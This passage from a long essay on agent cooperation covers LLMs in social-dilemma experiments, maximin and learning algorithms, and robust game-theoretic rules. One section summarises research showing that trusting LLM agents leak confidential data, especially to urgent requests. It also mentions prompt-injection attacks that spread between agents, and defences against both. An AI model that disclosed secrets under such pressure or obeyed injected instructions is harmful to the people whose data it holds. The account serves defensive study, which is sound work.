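|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by expected value | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| Pessimistic within the margin of error | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| Maximin | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| Wants to beat its partner | Hare | Hare | Hare |

If zero-sum training moved a model from the first row to the second or third, it would have made the model more pessimistic. A move to the last row would mean the training had changed the model's goals. The copies trained on shared rewards would show whether training on any game has the same effect.

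Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran an ordinary stag hunt with six language models, each told to maximise its own points. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to hunt the stag. Tewolde and colleagues think the two models had trouble identifying the better equilibrium. Pessimism could also explain the failures, but across the study's games GPT-5.2's written reasoning was among the least focused on uncertainty about other players. GPT-4o mentioned such uncertainty often, though it also sometimes chose at random to stay unpredictable when it knew another action was better.

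### Do language models forgive?

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Rewording the instructions made little difference.

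Distrust may not fully explain this, because GPT-4 also defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect only once. Defecting throughout earned it 95 points, while cooperating from the second round on would have earned 77. Since GPT-4 had every reason to expect cooperation, its defection suggests that it was trying to score more points. In another version, Akata and colleagues mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, and GPT-4 began to cooperate again. Its beliefs about why the partner had defected may have mattered too, although the remark could also have worked as a hint to be lenient.

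GPT-4 also failed to cooperate with a partner whose moves it could predict. The two players earned points only when they chose the same option, but each preferred a different one. The partner alternated between the options. GPT-4 could predict this from the fifth round, yet kept choosing its own favourite. It coordinated better when it had to state its prediction before choosing. Later models varied widely in a similar game in *FAIRGAME* (2025), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

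Not all language models play unforgivingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts GPT-4 with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which were more cooperative than people and especially forgiving of partners who rarely defected. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models against each other and against fixed strategies. The table shows how often three of them cooperated, depending on their partner's previous move.

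| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

All three hardly ever forgave a defection, but this does not make them all pessimists. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds, and a maximin player would never cooperate before it had any evidence about its partner. In addition, some partners were programs that always defect, and forgiving them only loses points.

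Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth. Nothing had happened to make its partners look less trustworthy, but they could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The models differed much less in competitive play and coordination. Training evidently has a large effect on how a model treats its partners, but we can't tell from these comparisons which part of the training is responsible.

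Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models in *From Apology to Action*. They told two copies of the same model how the previous round had gone, let both apologise, and then asked for their next move. After cooperating with a partner that had defected, Mistral Large 3 defected in 59 of 60 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39, Claude Opus 4.8 in 28 and GPT-5.5 in only 2. Mistral often apologised in this situation and then defected, even when its partner cooperated. This behaviour is equally consistent with fear and with a wish to exploit the partner.

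In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on part of its partner's penalty. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini had defected alone and then offered this compensation, both sides cooperated in the next round. Compensation from Claude or Mistral did not lead to mutual cooperation. Each trial ended after one further move, so the experiment cannot show whether the cooperation would have lasted.

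Retaliation can also be an attempt to restore cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded to their partner's reputation, past moves and facial expressions. One model's output gave creating "an incentive for them to switch back" to cooperation as part of its reason for defecting.

The clearest sign of doubt about partners comes from Tewolde and colleagues. The models they tested almost always defected (made the selfish choice) in one-shot social dilemmas. Their average payoff was 7 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). It rose to 59 when the same players met repeatedly, but only to 32 when partners changed every round and each player could see the new partner's record. In the games with changing partners, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about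 what others intended or would do, and almost none mentioned wanting to beat the other player.

More information did not resolve these doubts. When the models could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average payoff fell from 32 to 23. Tewolde and colleagues suspect the models handle long histories badly. Enforceable contracts worked best, with an average payoff of 80. Such a contract can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so it can lead both selfish and pessimistic players to cooperate.

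### When trusting another agent is dangerous

Some distrust is useful, because an agent that readily helps others may also give away secrets. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents in which one held confidential information and the other asked for help. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team's salaries. The other agent can give only the total, but it may add names and individual salaries. The researchers set the information holder's trust in the asking agent to low, default or high and counted how often the holder revealed more than the task required.

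| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase follows from how Xu and colleagues defined trust. A higher trust setting relaxed the agent's disclosure rules and made its answers more detailed, so the experiment partly tests the effect of looser permissions. Xu and colleagues also report that higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks, but the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B are the same as its leakage rates, so the benefits of trust remain unclear.

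Low trust did not guarantee secrecy either. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust setting, the leakage rate was 12% on one software framework and 38% on another. Agents also leaked more often when a request was urgent or outside the normal task (41% of cases) than when someone openly impersonated another person (20%). An agent that watches for obvious attackers may therefore miss the greater risk from ordinary colleagues making urgent requests.

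Trust also exposes agents to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or document that an agent will read. An agent that ignored every message would be safe from these attacks, but it could not work with anyone. Xu and colleagues review an earlier benchmark, AgentDojo, in which such attacks clearly reduced agents' performance across 97 tasks. They also describe research on malicious instructions that spread between agents. Defences could contain the spread, but often made the agents worse at coordinating.

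Xu and colleagues tested two defences against leaks that do not require the agents to trust each other less. The first divides the confidential information among several agents, so that none can release all of it. At high trust, this cut Llama-3-8B's leakage rate from 71% to 38%, but at low trust the extra messages raised the rate from 5% to 15%. The second adds a guardian agent that checks each answer before it is sent. This cut the high-trust rate to 36% and raised the low-trust rate less, from 5% to 9%. Both defences add messages and delay.

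## Can an agent cooperate and still guarantee itself a minimum?

A maximin hunter refuses to hunt stag because it might go home with nothing. But if two hunters will meet 100 times, one empty-handed day matters little. An agent that tries for the stag, but switches to hares for good after five failures, loses at most 15 in total. It still averages at least 2.85 a round, compared with 3 for always hunting hares. If its partner always joins in, it gains an extra 2 a round, or 200 over the series. If the partner either always joins in or never does, this strategy has a higher expected total than always hunting hares when the chance of a willing partner is above about 7%.

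This agent can still state its worst case in advance. It accepts a slightly lower guarantee over the whole series, and in return it gets the evidence that a hunter who only hunts hares never sees.

### Three demands on a learning agent

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a standard for agents that play the same known game many times and care about their average payoff. Such an agent should meet three requirements:

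1. Against any partner from a target class that the designer chooses, it earns almost as much as the best reply to that partner would.
2. Against a copy of itself, it earns almost as much as it would in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
3. Against anyone at all, it earns almost its security level.

"Almost" means within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Powers and Shoham's algorithm meets all three requirements when the target class consists of partners who choose their actions with fixed probabilities. It works as follows:

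1. Play the strategy that would pay most if the partner learned to make its best reply. In the stag hunt, that means hunting stag.
2. If this pays too little, switch at some random point to the best reply to what the partner has done so far.
3. After this trial period, check whether the partner's mix of actions has stayed the same. If it has, keep to the best reply to that mix. If it has not, go back to leading if leading paid well, and otherwise reply to the partner's recent actions.
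4. For the rest of the game, play maximin for a while whenever the average payoff drops noticeably below the security level.

A partner that learns will come to hunt stag with this agent, and both will get 5. If the partner hunts hare every time, the agent notices and does the same. The number of rounds the algorithm needs is proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{3}\,\frac{1}{\delta},$$

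where $b$ is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds.

The second requirement is weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection. The target class also excludes tit-for-tat, whose moves depend on the agent's. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) strengthened the requirement and broadened the target class. Copies must now reach an outcome that cannot be improved for both players at once, and the target class can include partners who respond to the last few rounds. On a large set of two-player games with payoffs from −1 to 1, two copies of the paper's simplest algorithm averaged 0.496 each, compared with 0.103 for two maximin players.

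### A budget for losses

*Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes M-Qubed, an agent that sees only its partner's actions, whereas Powers and Shoham's agent also knows its partner's payoffs. M-Qubed learns from experience the long-run value of each action, given what both players did in the previous round. It starts by assuming that every action is as good as the game allows, so it keeps trying risky actions until experience lowers its estimates.

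A budget limits what this optimism can cost. After $t$ rounds, the agent's accumulated loss is

$$L_t=\max\big(0,\;t\,(v-\bar r_t)\big),$$

where $v$ is its security level and $\bar r_t$ is its average payoff so far. If the loss ever reaches a limit $L^{\text{tol}}$, the agent plays maximin in every later round. Crandall and Goodrich prove that, when the lowest payoff is zero, its expected average is at least

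$$v-\frac{L^{\text{tol}}+v}{t}.$$

With a limit of 15 in the stag hunt, the agent averages at least 2.82 over 100 rounds and 2.998 over 10,000. (The bound includes an extra $v$ because the last failure can overshoot the limit.) Good rounds add to the budget. After 30 shared stags, the agent is 60 ahead of its security level, so its partner would have to let it down 25 times in a row to use up the budget.

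Crandall and Goodrich paired copies of M-Qubed in ten games, including the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In nine of them, the copies came close to the Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their security levels. When Crandall and Goodrich removed M-Qubed's features one at a time, removing its initial optimism harmed performance most. In a tournament of 17 learning algorithms over twelve games, M-Qubed narrowly achieved the highest average payoff (0.616, against 0.600 for the runner-up).

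Once the budget runs out, it is gone permanently, so an unlucky start can leave M-Qubed playing maximin with a partner who would have cooperated later. The agent also loses payoff on its tests when there is nothing to gain from them. In a simulated evolution over random games of pure conflict, M-Qubed spread at first by exploiting weak opponents. When only strong ones were left, it kept losing a little to them, and it had died out by about the thousandth generation.

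### Faster learners, and people

M-Qubed's tournament games lasted 300,000 rounds, far too many for dealings with people. The algorithm S++, introduced in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014), saves time by choosing among complete strategies that it computes from the rules before play begins. The version tested in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) had 13 strategies, including maximin, a simple learner and ten built around efficient joint plans. Half of those ten punish a partner who departs from the plan.

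S++ keeps an aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It chooses a strategy that could reach this level, follows it for several rounds, and then moves its aspiration towards what it earned. In Hawk-Dove against a copy of itself, it first tries to bully its partner. When that fails, its aspiration falls until fair strategies qualify, and the two copies settle on one.

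Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms on 144 types of game with two actions per player. The table shows how some of them ranked by average payoff at three game lengths, and their mean rank over the study's six measures.

| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean rank, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Manipulator (by Powers and Shoham) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
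| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 13.2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 (minimises external regret) | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |

S++ also had the best worst-case score at every length, although this only compares it with the other algorithms and does not prove a guaranteed minimum. Most such tournaments are run by inventors of algorithms, so the results call for some caution. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, a large independent comparison of older methods, found that ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the other player, beat many newer and more complicated designs.

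S++ was less successful with people. In four games, it and its human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did no better with each other, and *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014) also found that S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other. Crandall and colleagues then let the players exchange preset messages before each round, and extended S++ to announce its plans and take its partner's proposals into account. The messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, between two people and between a person and the algorithm.

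Two copies of the talking algorithm did even better. Many human players abandoned established cooperation, which nearly always cost them money, and a good number broke their promises. The algorithm rarely did either, although it sent more threats and insults and less praise than people did.

### Staking only what the other side has given away

M-Qubed accepts a small loss at the start. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2012) that in some repeated zero-sum games, an agent can take advantage of a weak opponent without accepting any expected loss, if it risks only what the opponent has already given away. Earlier work had held that this was impossible because any departure from the equilibrium strategy exposes the agent to a loss.

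In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent can't give anything away to an agent that randomises equally, so the agent never has anything it can safely stake. A variant could let the opponent forfeit a round, which gives the agent a penny. A sensible opponent never forfeits, but if this one does, the agent can stake that penny in the next round by showing heads for certain if it thinks heads is likely to match, and at worst it loses the penny it was given.

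The agent must not stake pennies that it won by luck. Suppose it randomises in the first round, stakes the penny if it wins, and then loses it to the opponent. It breaks even half the time and is a penny down the other half, so it loses half a penny on average. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule therefore measures winnings by what the agent's strategy would have earned on average against the opponent's actual move. In their tests on Kuhn poker, agents that staked everything the rule allowed did clearly better than agents that only chose among equilibrium strategies.

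In the stag hunt, a hare is worth exactly 3 whatever the partner does, so the partner can't give anything to an agent that hunts hares, and the agent never gets a stake. Someone has to supply the first 3. After that the rule works well, because every shared stag puts the agent 2 further ahead, and it can use the surplus to forgive later failures.

### Telling a friend from a foe

An agent could spend less on testing if it could tell early on what kind of partner it has. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, describe the whole range from hostile to friendly with a single number, $\beta$. In their model, the environment (which may be a partner) takes action $z$ with a probability proportional to

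$$Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}.$$

Here $Q(z)$ is the probability that the environment takes action $z$ when the agent has no influence on it, which is the case at $\beta=0$, and $U(z)$ is the agent's expected payoff if the environment takes that action. The environment becomes more like Littman's friend as $\beta$ rises and more like his foe as $\beta$ falls.

Their example is a machine with two levers that hides one reward per round behind one of them. By default, it puts the reward behind the first lever 40% of the time. If the agent always pulls the first lever, the formula implies that it gets the reward 64% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 20% when $\beta$ is −1 and 8% when $\beta$ is −2. If the agent instead picks a lever at random, it wins half the time with any of these machines, because its choices have no pattern for them to react to. An agent can therefore learn how a machine responds to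 it by being predictable for a while and watching where the rewards go. About 100 rounds would usually be enough to tell the friendly machine ($\beta = 1$) from the indifferent one ($\beta = 0$).

Ortega and Legg outline how an agent could do this continuously. It would start with probabilities for different values of $\beta$, update them after each round, and play the best reply to a value drawn from its current beliefs. The method needs extra assumptions, such as that the partner's attitude stays the same, which is a strong assumption about a partner with its own interests. The agent's estimate also depends partly on the game. In Stag Hunt, a self-interested partner looks friendly to an agent committed to hunting stag, because the partner's best reply is to hunt stag too. In Hawk-Dove, the same partner looks hostile to an agent committed to dove, because the partner's best reply is hawk.

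### When the worst case supports cooperation

The security level is a floor under the agent's own payoff, but it can also be a threat, like the one that enforced FolkEgal's joint plans in the grid games. By the folk theorem, if a game has no fixed end and the players care enough about the future, a Nash equilibrium can produce any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than the others could hold it to.

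In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 once. If its partner then defects for ever, it gets 1 in each later round instead of 3. With a probability $\delta$ of another round each time, cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;4+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds whenever $\delta$ is one third or more. An algorithm called Godfather, by Littman and Peter Stone, applies the same idea to any two-player game. It picks an outcome that suits it and gives its partner at least the security level, plays its own part, and punishes the partner for any departure until the partner returns to the plan. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, extended a successful strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to games too complex for a payoff table.

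In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, retreating to maximin both protects the agent and punishes its partner. In Hawk-Dove, dove protects the agent, but only hawk holds the partner down, and an agent playing hawk can lose 1 in every round that the partner fights back. An agent that wants to deter a bully therefore has to risk falling below its minimum. If an agent with a guarantee will always fall back on its security level in the end, a partner that knows this can play hawk until it does, and then exploit it like any other maximin player. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that their own criterion has this problem, and show that in this game two agents with such a guarantee can never be best replies to each other.

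Deposits avoid this problem because they change the payoffs before anyone plays. Suppose each hunter leaves a deposit with someone both trust, and a hunter who goes after a hare while the other hunts stag forfeits the deposit to the other. With a deposit of 3.5, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 3.5 instead of nothing. The worst case for stag is now better than a hare, so even a maximin agent hunts stag. Any compensation above 3 has this effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deposit of just over 1 removes both the fear of betrayal and the temptation to betray, since it leaves the lone defector with less than 3 and the lone cooperator with more than 1. If both hunters keep to the plan, they get their deposits back. But a maximin agent that thinks the holder might keep the money will still go after a hare.

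Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed another use of worst-case reasoning in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). Suppose two owners each send an agent to play Hawk-Dove, and neither owner can predict how the agents will play. The owners agree to replace a real fight, in which each owner loses 1, with a mock fight in which neither loses anything. They also instruct their agents to treat a mock fight as they would have treated a real one. If the agents follow this instruction, they choose as before, and the only change for the owners is that fights no longer harm them. For example, if each agent plays hawk half the time, each owner's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

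The instruction matters because, if the agents knew that fights were free, hawk would never be worse than dove, and they might fight every time and earn nothing. With the instruction, neither owner can end up worse off than before, however the agents play. An owner can therefore accept the arrangement without trusting the other side's agent to be peaceful or estimating how likely a fight is. But each owner must be sure that the other has really given the instruction, because an owner who secretly told its agent that fights are free would have the bolder agent.

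### Where the guarantees run out

All the guarantees for learning agents rely on spreading the loss from a test over many rounds. A single stag hunt has only one round, so an agent whose attempt to cooperate fails loses everything it could have secured. An agent that meets 100 different partners once each is somewhat better off. It can still give up 15 to find out how many of them hunt stag, but it can't punish the ones who don't, and a partner it will never see again has no reason to care how it responds.

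People cooperate in such encounters even without a guarantee. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, knew whether it was a person or a machine, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated about as often with language-model agents designed to be fair as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that almost always cooperated.

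A patient cheat is harder to deal with. Suppose a partner hunts stag 99 times, and the payoffs in the hundredth round are 100 times larger, so that a shared stag is worth 500 and a hare 300. By then the agent is 198 ahead of what hares alone would have brought. If it trusts its partner's record and the partner lets it down, it finishes with 495 instead of the 597 it would have had from hunting only hares. The agent has seen what the partner does when 3 is at stake, which is little evidence of what it does for 300. Ganzfried and Sandholm's accounting still protects the agent here, because it compares the possible loss with the surplus, regardless of the number of good rounds. With a surplus of 198, the agent can hunt stag with a probability of at most 66%.

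The proofs for M-Qubed and for Powers and Shoham's algorithm assume that every round has the same payoffs, so they do not cover games whose payoffs change from round to round. Crandall and colleagues list such games among the open problems.

A single move can also permanently limit what an agent can achieve, as one defection does with a partner who never forgives. Powers and colleagues pair that partner with its opposite, who cooperates until the agent first *cooperates* and then defects forever. If the agent could be facing either of them, any first move would permanently lose the cooperation of one. Their criterion therefore judges the agent only on what it can still achieve after the trial period, which is reasonable if the loss is a partner's goodwill.

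A budget for experiments is not reasonable if the loss could be the agent itself or the people who depend on it. If each failed stag hunt carried a 1% risk of death, five failures would kill the hunter about 5% of the time, and no later round could make up for it. In Powers and Shoham's formula, the number of rounds before the guarantee takes hold grows with the cube of the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so a gap 100 times wider means waiting a million times as long. When a loss is that large, the agent needs a way to learn without making the mistake itself, such as a mentor who already knows which partners are safe.

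## Can an agent be pessimistic about the world but not about its partners?

An agent that would lose too much by testing its partners can instead change which worst cases it considers possible. A hunter who goes after a stag may find no stag, or may find that no other hunter has come. The hunter may have good reason to fear the first outcome but little reason to fear the second, since the partner wants the stag too. Under several rules, the agent still plans for the worst case in the world but considers a narrower range of worst cases for its partner, or none.

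In one version of the stag hunt, a shared stag is still worth 5 to each hunter and a hare 3, but the probability that the stag is in the forest is between 90% and 100%. A hunter who is pessimistic about the forest but sure of its partner values the stag at 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. Another hunter's best estimate is that its partner will come with 80% probability, but the true figure could be as low as 60%. If this hunter is pessimistic about both the forest and its partner, it values the stag at 5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 2.7 and takes the hare.

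### Choosing the questions

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes being pessimistic about some questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and using expected value for others, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A hunter who is pessimistic only about the forest values the stag at 5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3.6 and hunts it.

To be pessimistic about the world but not about its partners, an agent needs to model the two separately. A hunter that records only its catch can't tell whether the forest was empty or its partner didn't show up. Cohen's example assumes a set of statements already labelled as truths or lies, and a designer would need similar labels for whether partners kept their word.

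A designer also can't simply make an agent pessimistic about things but not about people. Cohen's agent avoids lying because it assumes that people punish every lie, including those they have never seemed to notice. Exempting all human behaviour from pessimism would remove that assumption. The exemption has to be narrower, covering, for example, whether a partner keeps to a joint plan but not whether the partner would object to being deceived.

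Cohen also proposes making the agent less pessimistic overall, so that it excludes far-fetched models for being too complicated. A model in which the partner cheats on the 101st hunt fits a record of 100 good hunts. But it has to specify when the cheating starts, which makes it more complicated than a model in which the partner is reliable, so a moderately pessimistic agent can leave it out.

### Robust Markov games

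In a Markov game, several agents act in an environment whose state depends on what they all do. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, study a version in which each agent $i$ has an uncertainty set $U_i$ of ways the environment might work. If the agents follow the policies $\pi$, the value to agent $i$ is

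$$V_i(\pi)=\min_{P\in U_i} V_i(\pi,P),$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state. The partners' policies are part of $\pi$, so the worst case leaves them alone. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own worst-case value by changing only its own policy.

If both hunters go after the stag, each has a worst-case value of 4.5, and switching to the hare would give 3. Hunting stag together is therefore a robust equilibrium, unless the chance that the stag is there could fall below 60%. Hunting hare together is also a robust equilibrium. The rule doesn't determine which equilibrium the hunters will reach, and a hunter who doesn't know its partner's policy can't use it to choose what to hunt.

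Shi and colleagues show why caution about the environment is useful. In their example, a fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments for illegal fishing. When one parameter of the environment changes from 0.049 to 0.051, the ordinary equilibrium switches from him losing the licence to nobody punishing him. The robust equilibrium is the same in both cases.

Since each agent has its own worst case, two agents may prepare for worlds that can't both be real. Shi and colleagues note that a zero-sum game usually stops being zero-sum as a result. Suppose two people bet 1 on a coin that lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. Each assumes that the coin favours the other person, so each values the bet at −0.2 and would prefer to cancel it. Pessimism about the world can change what partners want from each other even when they trust each other completely. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games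 with Average Reward* (2025) leaves open how to handle a single worst-case world shared by all players.

Researchers trying to make these games easier to learn have also weakened the separation between world and partner. The data that Shi and colleagues' algorithm needs grows with the number of joint actions, which is almost 10 million for ten agents with five actions each. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent's uncertainty set covers the other agents' policies as well as the environment. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which each agent responds to the combined uncertainty that all the others create. A hunter of this kind knows only that hunting the stag succeeds about 80% of the time. With an allowance of 25 points, it values the stag at 2.75 and takes the hare, whether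 the failures come from absent stags or absent partners.

### Counting only betrayals that pay

Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, keeps the worst case for partners but removes the betrayals that would hurt the betrayer. Suppose that players are considering a tacit agreement $p$, which assigns a strategy to each of them. Ismail defines its value to player $i$ as

$$v_i(p)=\inf_{q\in D_i(p)} u_i(p_i,q).$$

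Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $p_i$ is that player's part of the agreement. The set $D_i(p)$ contains the others' agreed strategies and any change that would raise the payoff of the player making it if everyone else kept to the agreement. An agreement is an optimin point if no other agreement improves one player's value without lowering another's.

If the hunters agree on the stag, a partner who switches to the hare gets 3 instead of 4.5. The rule ignores this betrayal because the partner loses by it, so the agreement has a worst case of 4.5 for both hunters and is the only optimin point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner gains by breaking an agreement to cooperate. The rule counts that betrayal, so the agreement has a worst case of 0, and the optimin point is mutual defection.

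The size of the temptation to break an agreement also matters. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers differ, both players get the lower one, plus a bonus $r$ for whoever named it and minus $r$ for the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, both name 2. Suppose the players agree on 100. If $r$ is 2, a partner who switches to another single number gains only if it is 99, which leaves the honest player with 97. If $r$ is 50, a partner can profitably go as low as 51, which leaves the honest player with 1, less than the equilibrium payoff of 2. Ismail reports that people in experiments also name high numbers when $r$ is small and low ones when it is large.

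*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) proves that for every Nash equilibrium there is an optimin point that does at least as well for every player, even if the others make profitable deviations one at a time. It proposes this as a standard for judging AI systems in general-sum games.

However, optimin gives no weight to the hunters' doubts about each other, which are the main danger in the stag hunt. It would still recommend the stag if a hare were worth 4.4 and a shared stag 4.5. A partner who expects the agent to hunt hare loses nothing by hunting hare too, but optimin doesn't count this as a profitable betrayal of an agreement to hunt stag.

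### A limited departure from expected play

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, allow partners to depart from their expected behaviour for any reason, but only by a limited amount. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy $\bar p_i$ satisfies

$$\bar p_i\in\arg\max_{p_i}\ \min_{\sigma\in B_\varepsilon(\bar p_{-i})} U_i(p_i,\sigma),$$

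where $U_i$ is the expected payoff and $B_\varepsilon(\bar p_{-i})$ contains every way of playing that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of what the others do in equilibrium. In the simplest version, $\varepsilon$ is the amount of probability that can move from one action to another. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium, and if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, it is maximin.

Two hunters each expect the other to hunt stag, but allow for a probability $\varepsilon$ that the other won't come. Hunting stag is then worth $4.5(1-\varepsilon)$ to each, so hunting it together is an equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most one third. Hunting hare together is an equilibrium for every $\varepsilon$, so in this game more caution can only remove the better equilibrium.

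In other games, more caution raises both players' payoffs. Lanzetti and colleagues give the example of a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect.

| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Employee works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the employee works half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The employee gets 5 and the employer gets −2.5. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the employee works 70% of the time and the employer inspects 30%, and their payoffs rise to 5.6 and −0.1. The employee guards against more inspection than is likely, and so works more, which gives the employer less reason to inspect.

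An example with a self-driving car and a family at the roadside shows why a medium allowance can be best. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the car gets −50 and the family gets −100. Under maximin, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves. Lanzetti and colleagues find that when $\varepsilon$ is between 0.11 and 0.65, the only equilibrium is for the car to slow down while the family waits. If even 3% of pedestrians cross when they should wait, slowing down is better for the car on average than keeping its speed.

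### Partners of different types

A designer can also list the types of partner the agent may meet and have the agent use evidence to judge which type it is facing. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) models an unknown teammate this way. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) applies the approach to teams that must withstand faulty members.

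Suppose a reliable partner comes to 95% of hunts and a faulty one to 10%, and the hunter initially thinks 20% of partners are faulty. The chance that the partner comes is 78%, so the stag is worth 3.5. If the partner comes, the chance that it is faulty drops to 3% and the next stag is worth 4.2. If the partner stays away, that chance rises to 82% and the next stag is worth 1.1.

The hunter can still be pessimistic about the share of faulty partners. If the share could be as high as 30%, the first stag is worth 3.1 and the hunter goes after it. If it could be as high as 40%, the stag is worth 2.7 and the hunter takes the hare. This worst case is milder than maximin's because it assumes only that faulty partners are as common as they could be, while maximin assumes that this partner is faulty. The weakness of this approach is that any type the designer left off the list has zero probability,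 and evidence can't raise it.

The table shows how each rule values the stag when the hunter is pessimistic about the forest.

| What the hunter assumes about its partner | Value of the stag | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anything is possible (maximin) | 0 | Hare |
| It comes with a probability of at least 60% | 2.7 | Hare |
| It comes with 80% probability (selective pessimism) | 3.6 | Stag |
| It follows the joint plan (robust Markov game) | 4.5 | Stag |
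| It breaks the plan only if that pays (optimin) | 4.5 | Stag |
| It departs from the plan by up to 20 points | 3.6 | Stag |
| It departs from the plan by up to 40 points | 2.7 | Hare |
| It is faulty with 20% probability (Bayesian types) | 3.5 | Stag |

The robust Markov game and the limited-departure rule also allow both hunters to settle on the hare, so the values these methods give for the stag apply only if both hunters expect each other to hunt it.

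### Training partners that sabotage themselves

The same problem arises when developers train an agent against simulated partners. In a zero-sum game, they can train an adversary to find the agent's weaknesses and then train the agent to fix them. In a cooperative game, the adversary can lower the agent's score more easily by ruining the task for both of them.

Suppose the partner in the stag hunt has a third option, to frighten away all the animals, which leaves both hunters with −1. An adversary that minimises the agent's payoff will always choose this option, so the agent gets −1 whatever it does and has nothing to learn. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, because the adversary acts against its own interests in the game.

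Their remedy is to require every simulated partner to be rational towards somebody. If $O_i$ is the adversarial goal for partner $i$, training becomes

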